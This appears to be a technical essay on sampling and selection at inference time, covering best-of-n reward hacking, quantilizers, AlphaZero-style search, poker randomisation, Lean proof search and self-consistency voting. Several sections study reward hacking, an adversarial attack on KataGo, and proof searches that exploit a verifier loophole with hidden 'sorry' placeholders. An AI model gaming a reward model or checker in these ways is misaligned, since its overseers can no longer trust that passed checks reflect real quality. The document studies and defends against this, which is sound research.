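Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use "hacking threshold" for the setting where true quality peaks. They proved that as n grows, average quality must rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem's title, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", overstates the result, since steady improvement is one of the four cases. Because quality changes direction at most once, a developer who raises n and sees a clear peak can rule out a higher one further on.

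Finding the peak takes some outputs whose true quality is known, from experts or from a much more expensive model. One batch of m outputs is enough to estimate the result for every n up to m. Sort the batch from the lowest score to the highest. The output in position i is the winner of a random group of n with probability

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(m, n)

where C counts combinations, as in the pass@k estimate. Weighting each output's quality by this probability and adding up gives the expected quality of best-of-n. When n is close to m, the estimate rests on the few outputs at the very top and isn't worth much. Khalaf and colleagues' own program, HedgeTune, uses the same kind of data and solves for the point where the slope of expected quality is zero.

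HedgeTune can also tune two gentler methods. The first, soft best-of-n, draws n outputs and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × score). When λ is zero, all n outputs are equally likely to be picked, which is the same as drawing one sample. As λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. λ works like the inverse of a temperature, but it applies to the scores of whole outputs.

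Best-of-Poisson is best-of-n with n set to one plus a number drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. It almost reproduces the ideal result of post-training, in which each output's probability is multiplied by exp(reward/β). Khalaf and colleagues found a difference in KL divergence of at most 0.007 nats at equal average scores (after converting scores to ranks). A developer can therefore preview different strengths of post-training without training anything. Best-of-Poisson doesn't prevent over-optimisation, and output quality still collapses when μ is too high.

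One experiment generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made true quality fall as the score rose among the top-scoring responses. When this affected the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ gave about 10% higher quality than best-of-n from around 50 samples onward. Another experiment trained very small reward models on labels from a larger one, with a quarter of the labels wrong. Some of the small models' scores were at odds with true quality from the start. For those models, the best λ was zero, which means ignoring the reward model.

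These methods all tune one setting for the average prompt. Huang and colleagues point out that the safe n may differ from prompt to prompt and may be impossible to know in advance.

### Penalising unfamiliar outputs

A developer can instead look at each output and lower its score if the reward model is probably out of its depth. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this with a second, smaller network. They train it on ordinary outputs to predict the reward model's internal activations. On familiar text its predictions are good, and on strange text they are poor. The final score is

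score − λ × (prediction error)

with the error measured as a squared distance. The extra cost per output is about the same as running the reward model again.

They tried this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OASST, the weak reward model from Huang and colleagues' tests. The second network saw only GSM8K problems in training:

| Problems | Reward model alone, best n | Reward model alone, n = 512 | With the penalty, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
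|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K the penalty removed nearly all of the decline. On the other two sets the best policy was to drop the reward model and return the most familiar-looking output. That result is better evidence of the weakness of the reward model, OASST, than of the merits of caution, because OASST led the system to a wrong answer 98% of the time on BIG-Bench Hard. The test is worth repeating with a strong reward model.

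Yu and colleagues criticise InferenceTimePessimism as too conservative because it discourages all unusual outputs equally, even excellent ones. Their own penalty has a milder form of the same problem, because people draw hundreds of samples hoping for a rare, excellent answer, and such an answer may well look unfamiliar. Their proof that the penalty helps covers only a simplified, linear case, so it doesn't guarantee that quality never falls.

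### Labelling the outputs that win

Fixing the reward model itself requires finding its errors, and an expert with time to read only ten outputs is more likely to find them by reading winners of best-of-n than ordinary samples. In the example where 1% of outputs are worthless, ten ordinary samples have only a 10% chance of including a worthless one. Ten winners of best-of-100 almost always include at least one, since 63% of the winners are worthless.

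In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) prove how much the choice of outputs to label can matter in post-training, which can exploit a judge's errors in the same way. Their simplified model has K different bad outputs, all overrated by the judge, with a combined probability of ε under the original language model. Each expert label corrects the judge only on that output. With K = 100 and ε = 0.1%, their formulas imply with 95% confidence that at least a tenth of the trained model's outputs would be bad even after 71,000 labels on ordinary outputs. About 1,500 labels are enough if the labeled outputs come from what they call the envelope.

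Sampling from the envelope means optimising the model against the uncorrected judge, then drawing from the result with extra weight on its rarer outputs. Real judges generalise from their corrections, so the gap should be smaller in practice. In tests on clinical notes and on flattery, corrections reduced reward hacking when based on envelope samples but not when based on ordinary ones.

### How randomness can limit harm

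Best-of-n has one safety property that doesn't depend on the reward model at all. It can only return what the language model happens to draw. If a harmful output has probability p on each draw, then

chance of returning it ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^n ≤ n × p

This limit holds even if the reward model is designed to pick the most harmful output. If the chance p that a sample is harmful is 1 in 100,000, best-of-16 returns a harmful output at most 0.016% of the time, and best-of-256 at most 0.26%.

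A limit on the KL divergence is much weaker, although many developers use one to constrain post-training. Best-of-16 has a divergence of 1.8 nats, but another procedure with the same divergence could return the 1-in-100,000 output about 20% of the time. KL is an average over all outputs, so a large increase in the probability of one rare output adds little to it. Gao and colleagues similarly warn that small, well-targeted changes can alter a model's behaviour a great deal with little KL divergence.

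The n × p limit gives a rule for setting n. If a user can tolerate one harmful output per 10,000 uses, and the model produces one per million draws, n can be as high as 100. If quality peaks at a lower n, that lower number applies.

### Quantilizers

Best-of-n loses this protection as n grows. At n = 10,000, a harm with a 1-in-100,000 chance in a single sample can have a chance of almost 10%. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety, designed a rule that keeps the protection fixed. Her quantilizer, published in 2016, ranks actions by expected usefulness and picks one at random from the top fraction q of a trusted base distribution. The base might be the actions a person would plausibly take. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a machine that maximises its goal.

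The guarantee holds because no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Actions inside the top fraction become 1/q times as likely, and those outside it become impossible. If harm is never negative, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base.

If q = 1% and the base does harm once in 100,000 actions, the quantilizer does harm at most once in 1,000. It reaches that rate only if every harmful action ranks in the top 1%, which can easily happen when the harm comes from a shortcut that achieves the stated goal.

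A quantilizer is easy to apply to a language model. It draws 10,000 outputs, scores them and returns a random one of the top 100. The limit stays at 1 in 1,000 however many outputs it draws, as long as it keeps the top 1%. Best-of-100 has the same limit, but its winner ranks at the 99.0th percentile on average, compared with the 99.5th for the quantilizer's choice. MIRI reports Taylor's proof that no other rule with the same limit on harm does better.

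The choice of q still matters. In the earlier example with the worthless 1%, a quantilizer with q = 10% has an average quality of 8.6, better than best-of-n at any n, but with q = 1% it returns only worthless outputs.

The guarantee is useful only if the base rarely does harm. If the base does harm once in 100 actions, then with q = 1% the upper limit on the chance of harm is 100%, which guarantees nothing. It is also hard to show that the base's rate of harm is low. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that harm occurs less than once in 100,000 actions takes about 300,000 actions with no harm. A model trained on data from the internet is not a trusted base merely because it usually behaves well.

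Rare catastrophes are another difficulty, because the quantilizer can make them up to 100 times as likely, and for most purposes that isn't worth the risk. If the 1-in-100,000 event costs $10 billion, the expected cost per action is $100,000 for the base and as much as $10 million for the quantilizer.

The guarantee also weakens with repeated use. At 1 in 1,000 per action, the chance of at least one harmful action in 1,000 is 63%, compared with 1% for the base. The problem is worse when actions build on each other. If a disaster takes ten unusual steps in a row, and the base takes each step one time in ten, the base gets there once in 10 billion attempts. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% at every step could get there every time. Ranking complete ten-step plans keeps the multiplier at 10, so the disaster happens at most once in a billion attempts, but the system then has to commit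 to a plan before it sees how the early steps turn out. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, assuming the costs are independent.

The guarantee also covers only one kind of mistake. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proved that quantilizing gives the best worst-case result when the stated goal may overrate actions without limit but can't underrate them by more than a fixed amount. If the goal may underrate actions without limit but can overrate them only by a fixed amount, either copying the base or maximising the goal has a better guarantee than quantilizing. If both kinds of error are unlimited, only copying has any guarantee.

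Carey then tested quantilizers in three simple games with misleading goals, using human play as the base. In one, the program had to make a hopping figure move forward, but it was rewarded for making the figure lean forward. The program that maximised this reward made the figure lean over and fall. Quantilizers beat the maximisers in all three games. Compared with plain imitation, choosing from the top 1% of human attempts was clearly better in the hopping game, but quantilizers were somewhat worse in the other two. One of those two was pinball, the only game where the guarantee applied. Carey had only 380 recorded games of pinball, so a program learning from a small top fraction of them had very little data.

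The LessWrong entry *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. This seems right for an agent that plans freely in the world, because nobody can write down a safe distribution over all its possible plans. But a language model answering one question at a time already provides a base distribution to sample from, and we can at least estimate how often its answers are harmful.

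## Searching at random in games and formal proofs

A reward model only estimates quality, so heavy selection on its scores is risky. Board games such as Go and chess avoid this problem at the end of play because the rules determine who won. A practice game between two copies of a program meets all five premises for sampling freely. The rules give every finished game a result, they never count a loss as a win, and winning is the goal. The moves change nothing outside the computer, and losing uses up only computing time. The program can also return to any earlier position and try something else.

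Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 from the rules alone, by playing against itself. Its successor AlphaZero did the same for chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go. Both use a lot of randomness in training and almost none in matches.

### How the search picks a move to examine

No program can examine every chess position. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, puts the number at about 10^47. AlphaZero examines 80,000 a second, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), so examining them all would take about 4 × 10^34 years.

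A neural network narrows the search. For any position, it gives each legal move a probability, called the prior, and estimates the result of the game as a value from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). The program then builds a tree, with the current position at the root and possible later positions branching off it. AlphaGo Zero repeated these steps 1,600 times per move:

1. Start at the root and keep following the move with the highest selection score until reaching a new position.
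2. Run the network on that position to get its priors and its value.
3. Go back up the path, add one to each move's visit count, and include the new value in each move's average, with the sign reversed for the opponent's moves.

The selection score of a move is

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the move's average value so far, P is its prior, n is its visit count, N is the total for all moves in that position, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that the search has neglected. Here is an example after 100 visits, with c = 1:

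| Move | Prior | Visits | Average value | Bonus | Selection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 80 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.62 |
| B | 30% | 19 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| C | 10% | 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The search tries C next, although C has the lowest average, because one visit is weak evidence of its value. If the second visit also gives 0.30, C's score drops to 0.63 and the search tries B next.

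### Where AlphaGo Zero adds randomness

The selection rule itself is not random. A program that used nothing else would play much the same game against itself over and over, and it would never look at a good move whose prior was close to zero. During training, AlphaGo Zero therefore changes the priors at the root:

P = 0.75 × p + 0.25 × η

Here p is the network's probability for the move and η is the move's share of random noise. The shares add up to one and come from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how evenly they are spread. A low α puts most of the noise on a few moves. AlphaZero used 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, because a game with more legal moves needs a lower α to keep the noise concentrated.

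Suppose a move has a prior of 0.01%. Even after 1,600 simulations its bonus is only 0.0001 × 40, or 0.004, so the search never tries it if some other move is worth 0.5. If the move happens to receive 20% of the noise, its prior rises to 5% and its bonus reaches 0.6 after about 150 simulations, so the search tries it. The search then visits the move many more times only if its average value turns out to be high. In that case the network, which trains to predict the visit counts, will give similar moves a higher prior in later games.

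The second random step is the choice of the move to play. AlphaGo Zero picks each move with probability

n^(1/τ) / (sum of n^(1/τ) over all moves)

where τ is the temperature. This is the softmax formula from language models, with the logarithm of the visit count as the score. Take three moves with 1,000, 500 and 100 visits:

| Temperature | 1,000 visits | 500 visits | 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
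| 2 | 49% | 35% | 16% |
| 1 | 63% | 31% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 20% | 1% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In training games, AlphaGo Zero used a temperature of 1 for the first 30 moves and close to 0 after that. This made the openings varied while keeping later play accurate enough for the result to be informative about the positions reached. If each of those 30 moves had a 6% chance of being the weakest option, 84% of games would contain at least one such move. Weak moves are useful in training games because the network has to learn how to punish mistakes and recover from them.

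In the games that tested its strength, AlphaGo Zero used a temperature close to 0 from the first move. It took the most visited move rather than the one with the highest average value. This is sensible because a move visited only once can have the highest average by luck. After three days and 4.9 million training games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

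### What the rules don't check

The rules judge only finished games. Until then the program relies on the network's values, which are learned estimates and can be wrong.

To save time, AlphaGo Zero resigned training games when its value estimate fell below a threshold. Resigning a game hid whether it could have been won, so the program played 10% of games to the end regardless. It used those games to set the threshold so that fewer than 5% of the games it would have resigned were winnable. Anyone with a fast, fallible checker and a slow, exact one can measure the fast checker's errors in the same way, by sending a random sample of cases to the exact one.

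Errors that never come up in practice games are harder to find. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a Go program that also learned by self-play. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It doesn't play Go well, but it lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo fails to react until it's too late to save the stones. The same strategy, unchanged, beat other strong Go programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

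Random exploration is poor at finding such weaknesses because it stays close to ordinary play. If a losing position takes 20 unusual moves to reach, and each has a 5% chance, self-play reaches it about once in 10^26 games, while an opponent trained to win reaches it every time. Playing more randomly in matches would not have helped KataGo much either, because the attack is a general strategy that doesn't depend on KataGo repeating a fixed series of moves.

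KataGo's developer added positions from the attack to KataGo's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the result by training the attackers further. A new attacker won 65% of its games against a version from December 2023 that used 4,096 search visits per move. The developer then added that attacker's games to the training, but another attacker won 56% against a version from May 2024, even at 65,536 visits per move. A different attack also appeared, which tricks KataGo into giving away two stones.

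These percentages come from different attackers and different amounts of search, so they don't measure steady progress. Still, the later win rates are well below 97%, which suggests that the training made attacks harder to find, though it clearly didn't remove the weakness. The weakness hardly matters to someone who wants a strong practice partner, but it would matter a great deal if an adversary could profit from each loss. Like best-of-n, search also favors overrated options, because it picks the moves that the network values most.

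### Games that need random play in earnest

In chess and Go, both players see the whole board, so in principle some single move is always at least as good as choosing randomly among several. Poker is different because players hide their cards, and predictable betting reveals them.

Suppose that player A holds a winning hand half the time and a losing hand half the time, and only A knows which. The pot holds $100. A can bet another $100 or show the cards without betting. If A bets, player B can call by matching the bet, or fold and give up the pot. A always bets with a winning hand. The remaining decision is how often to bluff, meaning to bet with a losing one:

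| A's bluffing with a losing hand | B's best reply | A's average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Always fold | $50 |
| Always | Always call | $50 |
| Half the time, at random | Makes no difference | $75 |
| Half the time, but B can predict when | Call only the bluffs | $25 |

Bluffing at random half the time earns A $75 whatever B does. Game theorists call such a plan a mixed strategy. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in every two-player game with finitely many options, where one player's gain is the other's loss, each player has a mixed strategy that guarantees the best possible worst case. Pluribus, a program that beat top professionals at six-player poker in 2019, also picks its actions at random, using probabilities it computed largely by playing against itself.

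Lowering the temperature reduces A's winnings here. If the bet is $50 instead of $100, A should bluff one time in three, which is worth about $67. Sampling from those probabilities at temperature 0.5 cuts the bluffs to one in five. B can then fold every time, and A's winnings fall to $60. With greedy choice, A never bluffs and wins $50. The draws also have to be secret. An opponent who learned a fixed random seed could predict every bluff, and the last row of the table shows that this is worse for A than not bluffing at all.

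### Proof search has no final move

Writing a proof in the Lean proof assistant is a little like playing a one-player game. The position is the list of statements still to prove, a move is a tactic, and the kernel takes the place of the rules. A tactic can split one statement into several, all of which must be proved.

A proof search can keep exploring at random even on a real problem, because it can drop any branch that fails, and the failed attempts don't appear in the finished proof. A Go player can't take back a doubtful move in a match, which is why AlphaGo Zero used a lower temperature there.

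*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which applies AlphaZero's approach to Lean. A network proposes tactics and estimates how many steps remain, and a tree search uses both to decide what to try. To get enough practice problems, the team had a language model translate about a million problems into some 80 million formal statements. Many translations were wrong, but this did little harm in training because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated statement, and Lean's kernel could check the result.

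AlphaProof also trains while it works on the hardest problems. It generates many variants of a problem, such as special cases and simpler versions, and learns from the ones it proves. This takes a lot of computation. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, had solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score. AlphaProof solved three of them, including one that only five contestants solved, but it needed days for some of them, while contestants get nine hours in total. People translated the competition problems into Lean by hand, because a proof of a mistranslated problem would have been worthless.

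### When tree search beats independent attempts

A developer with a proof kernel could skip the tree and just draw many complete proofs. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, a study from August, compared the two with the same models and the same number of complete proof attempts. Their search works on plans in ordinary language:

1. Pick the most promising unfinished plan, using a formula that adds a bonus for rarely visited ones.
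2. Have the model propose four possible next steps.
3. For each step, have the model write several complete Lean proofs that follow the plan, and record the share that Lean accepts.
4. Have the model rate the step five times at a temperature of 0.3, and average the ratings.
5. Add the two scores and pass the total back up the tree.

The temperature for proposing steps starts at 0.7 and falls as the plan gets longer:

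temperature = 0.7 × e^(−0.12 × d) × e^(−0.03 × ln(1 + i))

where d is the depth in the tree and i counts the rounds of search. Three steps into a plan, in the fourth round, it is about 0.47, and nearly all of the fall comes from the depth. Varied openings followed by more careful play is also what AlphaGo Zero did in training.

On MiniF2F, a set of competition problems in Lean, 32 attempts per problem gave these success rates:

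| Model | Independent proofs | Search, falling temperature | Search, temperature fixed at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover (7 billion parameters) | 62.8% | 64.3% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (7 billion) | 75.2% | 77.1% | 74.6% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 (8 billion) | 82.4% | 84.2% | 81.9% |

Goedel-Prover solved 85.6% with 64 guided attempts, slightly more than the 84.7% it solved with 256 independent ones. With the temperature fixed, however, the search did slightly worse than no search. Vamshi and Yang conclude that the falling temperature schedule is critical, but they compared it only with a fixed temperature of 0.7, so a fixed 0.5 might have worked as well.

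The search also needed the kernel's verdicts to guide it. When Vamshi and Yang steered it by the model's own ratings alone, DeepSeek-Prover's success rate fell to 73.7% and Goedel-Prover's to 81.6%, again no better than independent attempts. Spreading the steps over several rounds helped too, because feedback from each round could guide the next. With Goedel-Prover, proposing all 16 steps in one round gave 82.1%, compared with 84.2% for four rounds of four. Sixteen rounds of one step reached 84.3% but took nearly twice as long as the four rounds.

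A search can also learn to return to a loophole, because a false proof that passes the check sends the same reward up the tree as a real one. The experiments used a version of Lean from before the `apply?` fix. On PutnamBench, a harder set of competition problems, DeepSeek-Prover appeared to solve 44 of 659 problems with search and 128 attempts, but 19 of those proofs depended on a hidden "sorry". With independent sampling, 8 of 18 proofs did. The share of false proofs was about the same (43% and 44%), so in this case the search seems to have found more proofs of both kinds. Vamshi and Yang don't attribute the false proofs to the search. After they removed those proofs, the search still led by 25 problems to 10.

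### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

By late 2026, language models were finding proofs of major open problems. In early October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that resolve 372 open problems. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes that this was under 10% of the problems OpenAI had given its system. If a proof checker's kernel checks the successes, the failures on the other 90% waste only computing time.

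Only about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean. By mid-November, OpenAI had retracted three because of a sign error, and none had Lean code. We would expect this if Lean catches such errors, but it's weak evidence, because three manuscripts picked at random would all lack Lean code about one time in six.

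On October 26, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with n on-off switches and a list of conditions, each involving three switches. The task is to determine whether any setting of the switches meets all the conditions. Trying every setting takes 2^n steps. The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, was that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(c × n) steps. Many results about the difficulty of other problems depended on it.

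OpenAI's algorithm takes about 2^(C × r × n) steps, where C is a constant and

r = log log n / √(log n)

As n grows, r shrinks toward zero, so C × r eventually falls below any proposed c. This refutes the hypothesis, but r shrinks extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms, r is 1 for 65,536 switches and still 0.5 for 2^256, which is not far short of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every setting on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 switches and conditions. The result is important for theory but has no practical use for solving puzzles.

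Very little is public about how the two systems searched. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. OpenAI's model found its algorithm the same day. Neither announcement gives the sampling temperature, number of attempts or selection method.

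This gap doesn't matter for judging the result. If one token in a million introduced a mistake, a search of 14 million tokens would contain about 14 mistakes. Lean would have rejected the final argument if any of them had remained in it, and mistakes elsewhere in the search don't affect the theorem. A reader doesn't need to know whether the model reached the proof by careful reasoning or by luck.

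A reader needs to know which theorem Lean checked. OpenAI formalised a version with (log log n)² in place of log log n, a difference that Lance Fortnow pointed out in general terms in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). This makes the algorithm slower, but r still shrinks to zero, so the weaker theorem also refutes the hypothesis. Szeider read OpenAI's Lean statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result with this weaker bound. Anthropic had AI models compare its Lean proof with the printed one, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). The same models had written the proof, so they could repeat a misreading when checking it. However, the formal statement is short enough for a person to check without following the proof.

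Within days, other researchers had posted simpler proofs. These were meant to help people understand why a theorem holds, since a kernel's check shows only that it does. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as raw research data and asks outside experts to organise groups that can interpret them.

### A proof too long to read

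Lean can also verify proofs that nobody could check by reading. In August 2026, Claude worked for 11 days, largely on its own, to write the first complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved on paper in the 1990s. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and contains no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

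The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November went much further. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on it with Claude for months and released about 17 million lines of Lean with no readable paper. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading the code nonstop at one line per second would take more than six months. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the Lean community certified it the next day. They confirmed that the code compiles, its formal statement matches the hypothesis, it proves that statement, and it doesn't rely on a kernel bug.

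Alpöge guided Claude closely for months, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. The kernel applies the same test to both. On the day the Lean community certified Alpöge's proof, another mathematician's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis appeared, written by hand and without Lean code. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours, but if they had found none, nobody could have been sure the proof was right.

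## Voting among samples when nothing checks the answer

Most questions people ask language models come without a proof kernel, a test suite or an answer key, but a developer can still draw several answers and compare them. If nine samples out of ten give the same date for a treaty, that date looks safer than one that came up twice, though how much safer depends on why the samples agree.

### How self-consistency works

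Self-consistency means drawing several reasoned answers and returning the most common final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method at Google:

1. Show the model a few worked examples, so that it writes out its reasoning before it answers.
2. Sample many solutions to the same question (they used 40).
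3. Take the final answer from each solution and ignore the reasoning.
4. Return the answer that occurs most often.

One test question asks for the distance between a cyclist's two stops on a 60-mile trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B left out the last 15 miles and answered 40. Two sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25, by different routes. One subtracted both distances from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45. Voting relies on different lines of correct reasoning reaching the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different answers.

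Voting needs a temperature above 0, because greedy decoding would produce nearly the same solution 40 times. Wang and colleagues used 0.7 for PaLM and GPT-3 and 0.5 for two other models. PaLM's accuracy rose from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4% with the vote on the grade-school problems in GSM8K, and from 35.8% to 48.3% on a set of algebra questions. The weakest model rose only from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K. Five or ten samples usually gave most of the benefit. These models are obsolete, but the method is still widely used.

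### When the most common answer is wrong

Suppose a question has only two possible answers, and each sample is right with probability 60%, independently of the others. A vote among 11 samples is right if at least six of them are:

Σ C(11, i) × 0.6^i × 0.4^(11−i), for i from 6 to 11

If each sample is independently right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right about 75% of the time with 11 samples and about 98% with 101. If each sample is right only 40% of the time, adding samples makes the vote less accurate, and it is right about 25% of the time with 11 samples and 2% with 101.

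With more than two possible answers, the right one doesn't need a majority. If it comes up 30% of the time and seven wrong answers come up 10% each, a vote among 101 samples is right more than 99% of the time. Trouble starts when one wrong answer is more popular than the right one. Here a wrong answer has a 45% chance, the right answer has 30%, and the remaining 25% is spread over many others:

| Samples | Vote returns the right answer | Vote returns the popular wrong answer | Right answer appears at least once |
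|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 45% | 30% |
| 11 | 28% | 72% | 98% |
| 41 | 13% | 87% | almost 100% |
| 101 | 4% | 96% | almost 100% |

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove the general result. As the number of samples grows, the accuracy of the vote approaches the share of problems whose most common answer is right. Coverage keeps rising in the meantime, because it only takes one correct attempt. They measured both on logs that other researchers had released, including those of Brown and colleagues:

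| Problems | Model | Attempts per problem | At least one attempt right | Vote right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 10,000 | 100% | 87% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 10,000 | 100% | 97% |
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 256 | 88% | 45% |

The gap between the last two columns somewhat overstates how much a better way of choosing an answer could help, because some of the correct answers among 10,000 attempts are lucky guesses.

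On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a single attempt was right about 27% of the time, so voting helped a lot before levelling off at around 64 samples. Only 20% of the problems had a success rate above one half, so more than half of the vote's successes came from problems that the model usually got wrong, but with scattered wrong answers. The paper's title fits individual problems with a popular wrong answer, but the averages in these logs levelled off rather than falling. Mixing temperatures can raise coverage, but it helps a vote only if it changes which answer is the most common.

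### Why 10,000 attempts can count as two

Bay and Yearick describe a second limit, which concerns how well repeated attempts measure a model's average accuracy. If r is the correlation between two attempts at the same problem (how strongly the success of one predicts the success of the other), then n attempts are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. This is the effective sample size, a formula that survey researchers use when they interview several people from one household. As n grows, it approaches 1/r. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, r was 0.47, so 10,000 attempts at each problem were worth about two.

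Attempts at the same problem are correlated because problems differ in difficulty. If a model has solved an easy problem nine times, a tenth success adds almost no information about how it will do on other problems. Adding problems therefore improves an estimate of the model's average accuracy more than adding the same number of attempts at existing problems. With r at 0.47, ten attempts at each of 100 problems are worth 191 independent attempts, while one attempt at each of 1,000 problems is worth 1,000.

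This formula doesn't limit how accurate voting can be. On any given problem, the attempts are practically independent. Bay and Yearick compared five separate runs on the same problems and found a remaining correlation of about 0.0007. Ten thousand attempts at one problem almost certainly show which answer the model gives most often. Voting stops improving accuracy because that answer is wrong on some problems, and making the attempts more independent would not change that.

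### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Models that reason at length before answering make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes coincide more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this on two sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight model that can run with reasoning on or off. He drew eight answers per problem at temperature 0.6 and measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match:

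Σ n_a × (n_a − 1) / (n × (n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong answers, and n_a is the number of those that give answer a. If a model gives five wrong answers, three of them identical and the other two different from those and from each other, the chance that two picked at random match is 6/20, or 30%.

Turning reasoning on raised this figure in all ten comparisons (five sets of problems, two model sizes). On MATH-500 it went from 38% to 51% for the smaller model and from 30% to 49% for the larger. The effect remained when Althoubi compared only problems on which both modes had made at least two errors, so it isn't just a result of the reasoning mode failing on different problems.

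Voting lost less than might be expected because reasoning also reduced the share of problems with fewer than half of the answers right, from 37% to 14%. On MATH-500, voting among eight samples captured about a quarter of the possible improvement over a single sample, in both reasoning and non-reasoning models. But when a reasoning model is wrong, its samples are more likely to be wrong together.

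Giving more weight to samples that seem confident didn't help either. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods on eight models and five sets of problems, and none of the 280 combinations beat the plain vote by a statistically significant margin. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time.

### Panels of different models

Samples from one model share its training, so a developer can ask several companies' models instead. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, used a panel of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Qwen3-235B first wrote 12 candidate solutions to each problem. Each panel member then solved the problem once without seeing the candidates, and the panel's most common answer determined which candidate to return.

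| Problems | Vote among the 12 candidates | One model scores the candidates | Panel | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 problems) | 36.7% | 30.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| OlympiadBench (674) | 65.4% | 62.2% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| MATH-500 (500) | 95.2% | 93.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| GPQA (198) | 33.3% | 26.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |

The large gain on AIME amounts to only six problems, so the OlympiadBench result is better evidence. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The scores on it are surprisingly low for models this strong, and the small gain could be due to chance.

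A panel might do better only because some of its members are better than the model that wrote the candidates. To test this, Liu compared panels of distinct models with repeated samples from one model of similar accuracy. The panels still scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher on AIME 2024. Liu also concedes that when the members are very unequal, the panel's vote doesn't beat its strongest member. Someone who already knows which model is best for a task may do just as well using it alone.

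The correlation between errors was 0.68 for samples from one model, 0.52 for different Qwen models and 0.47 for models from different companies. Correlation makes unanimous mistakes much more common. For example, four models might each be wrong 20% of the time, with half of their wrong answers being the same popular mistake. If their errors were independent, all four would make that mistake on (0.2 × 0.5)^4, or 0.01%, of questions. With a correlation of 0.5, Liu's formula gives 0.44%.

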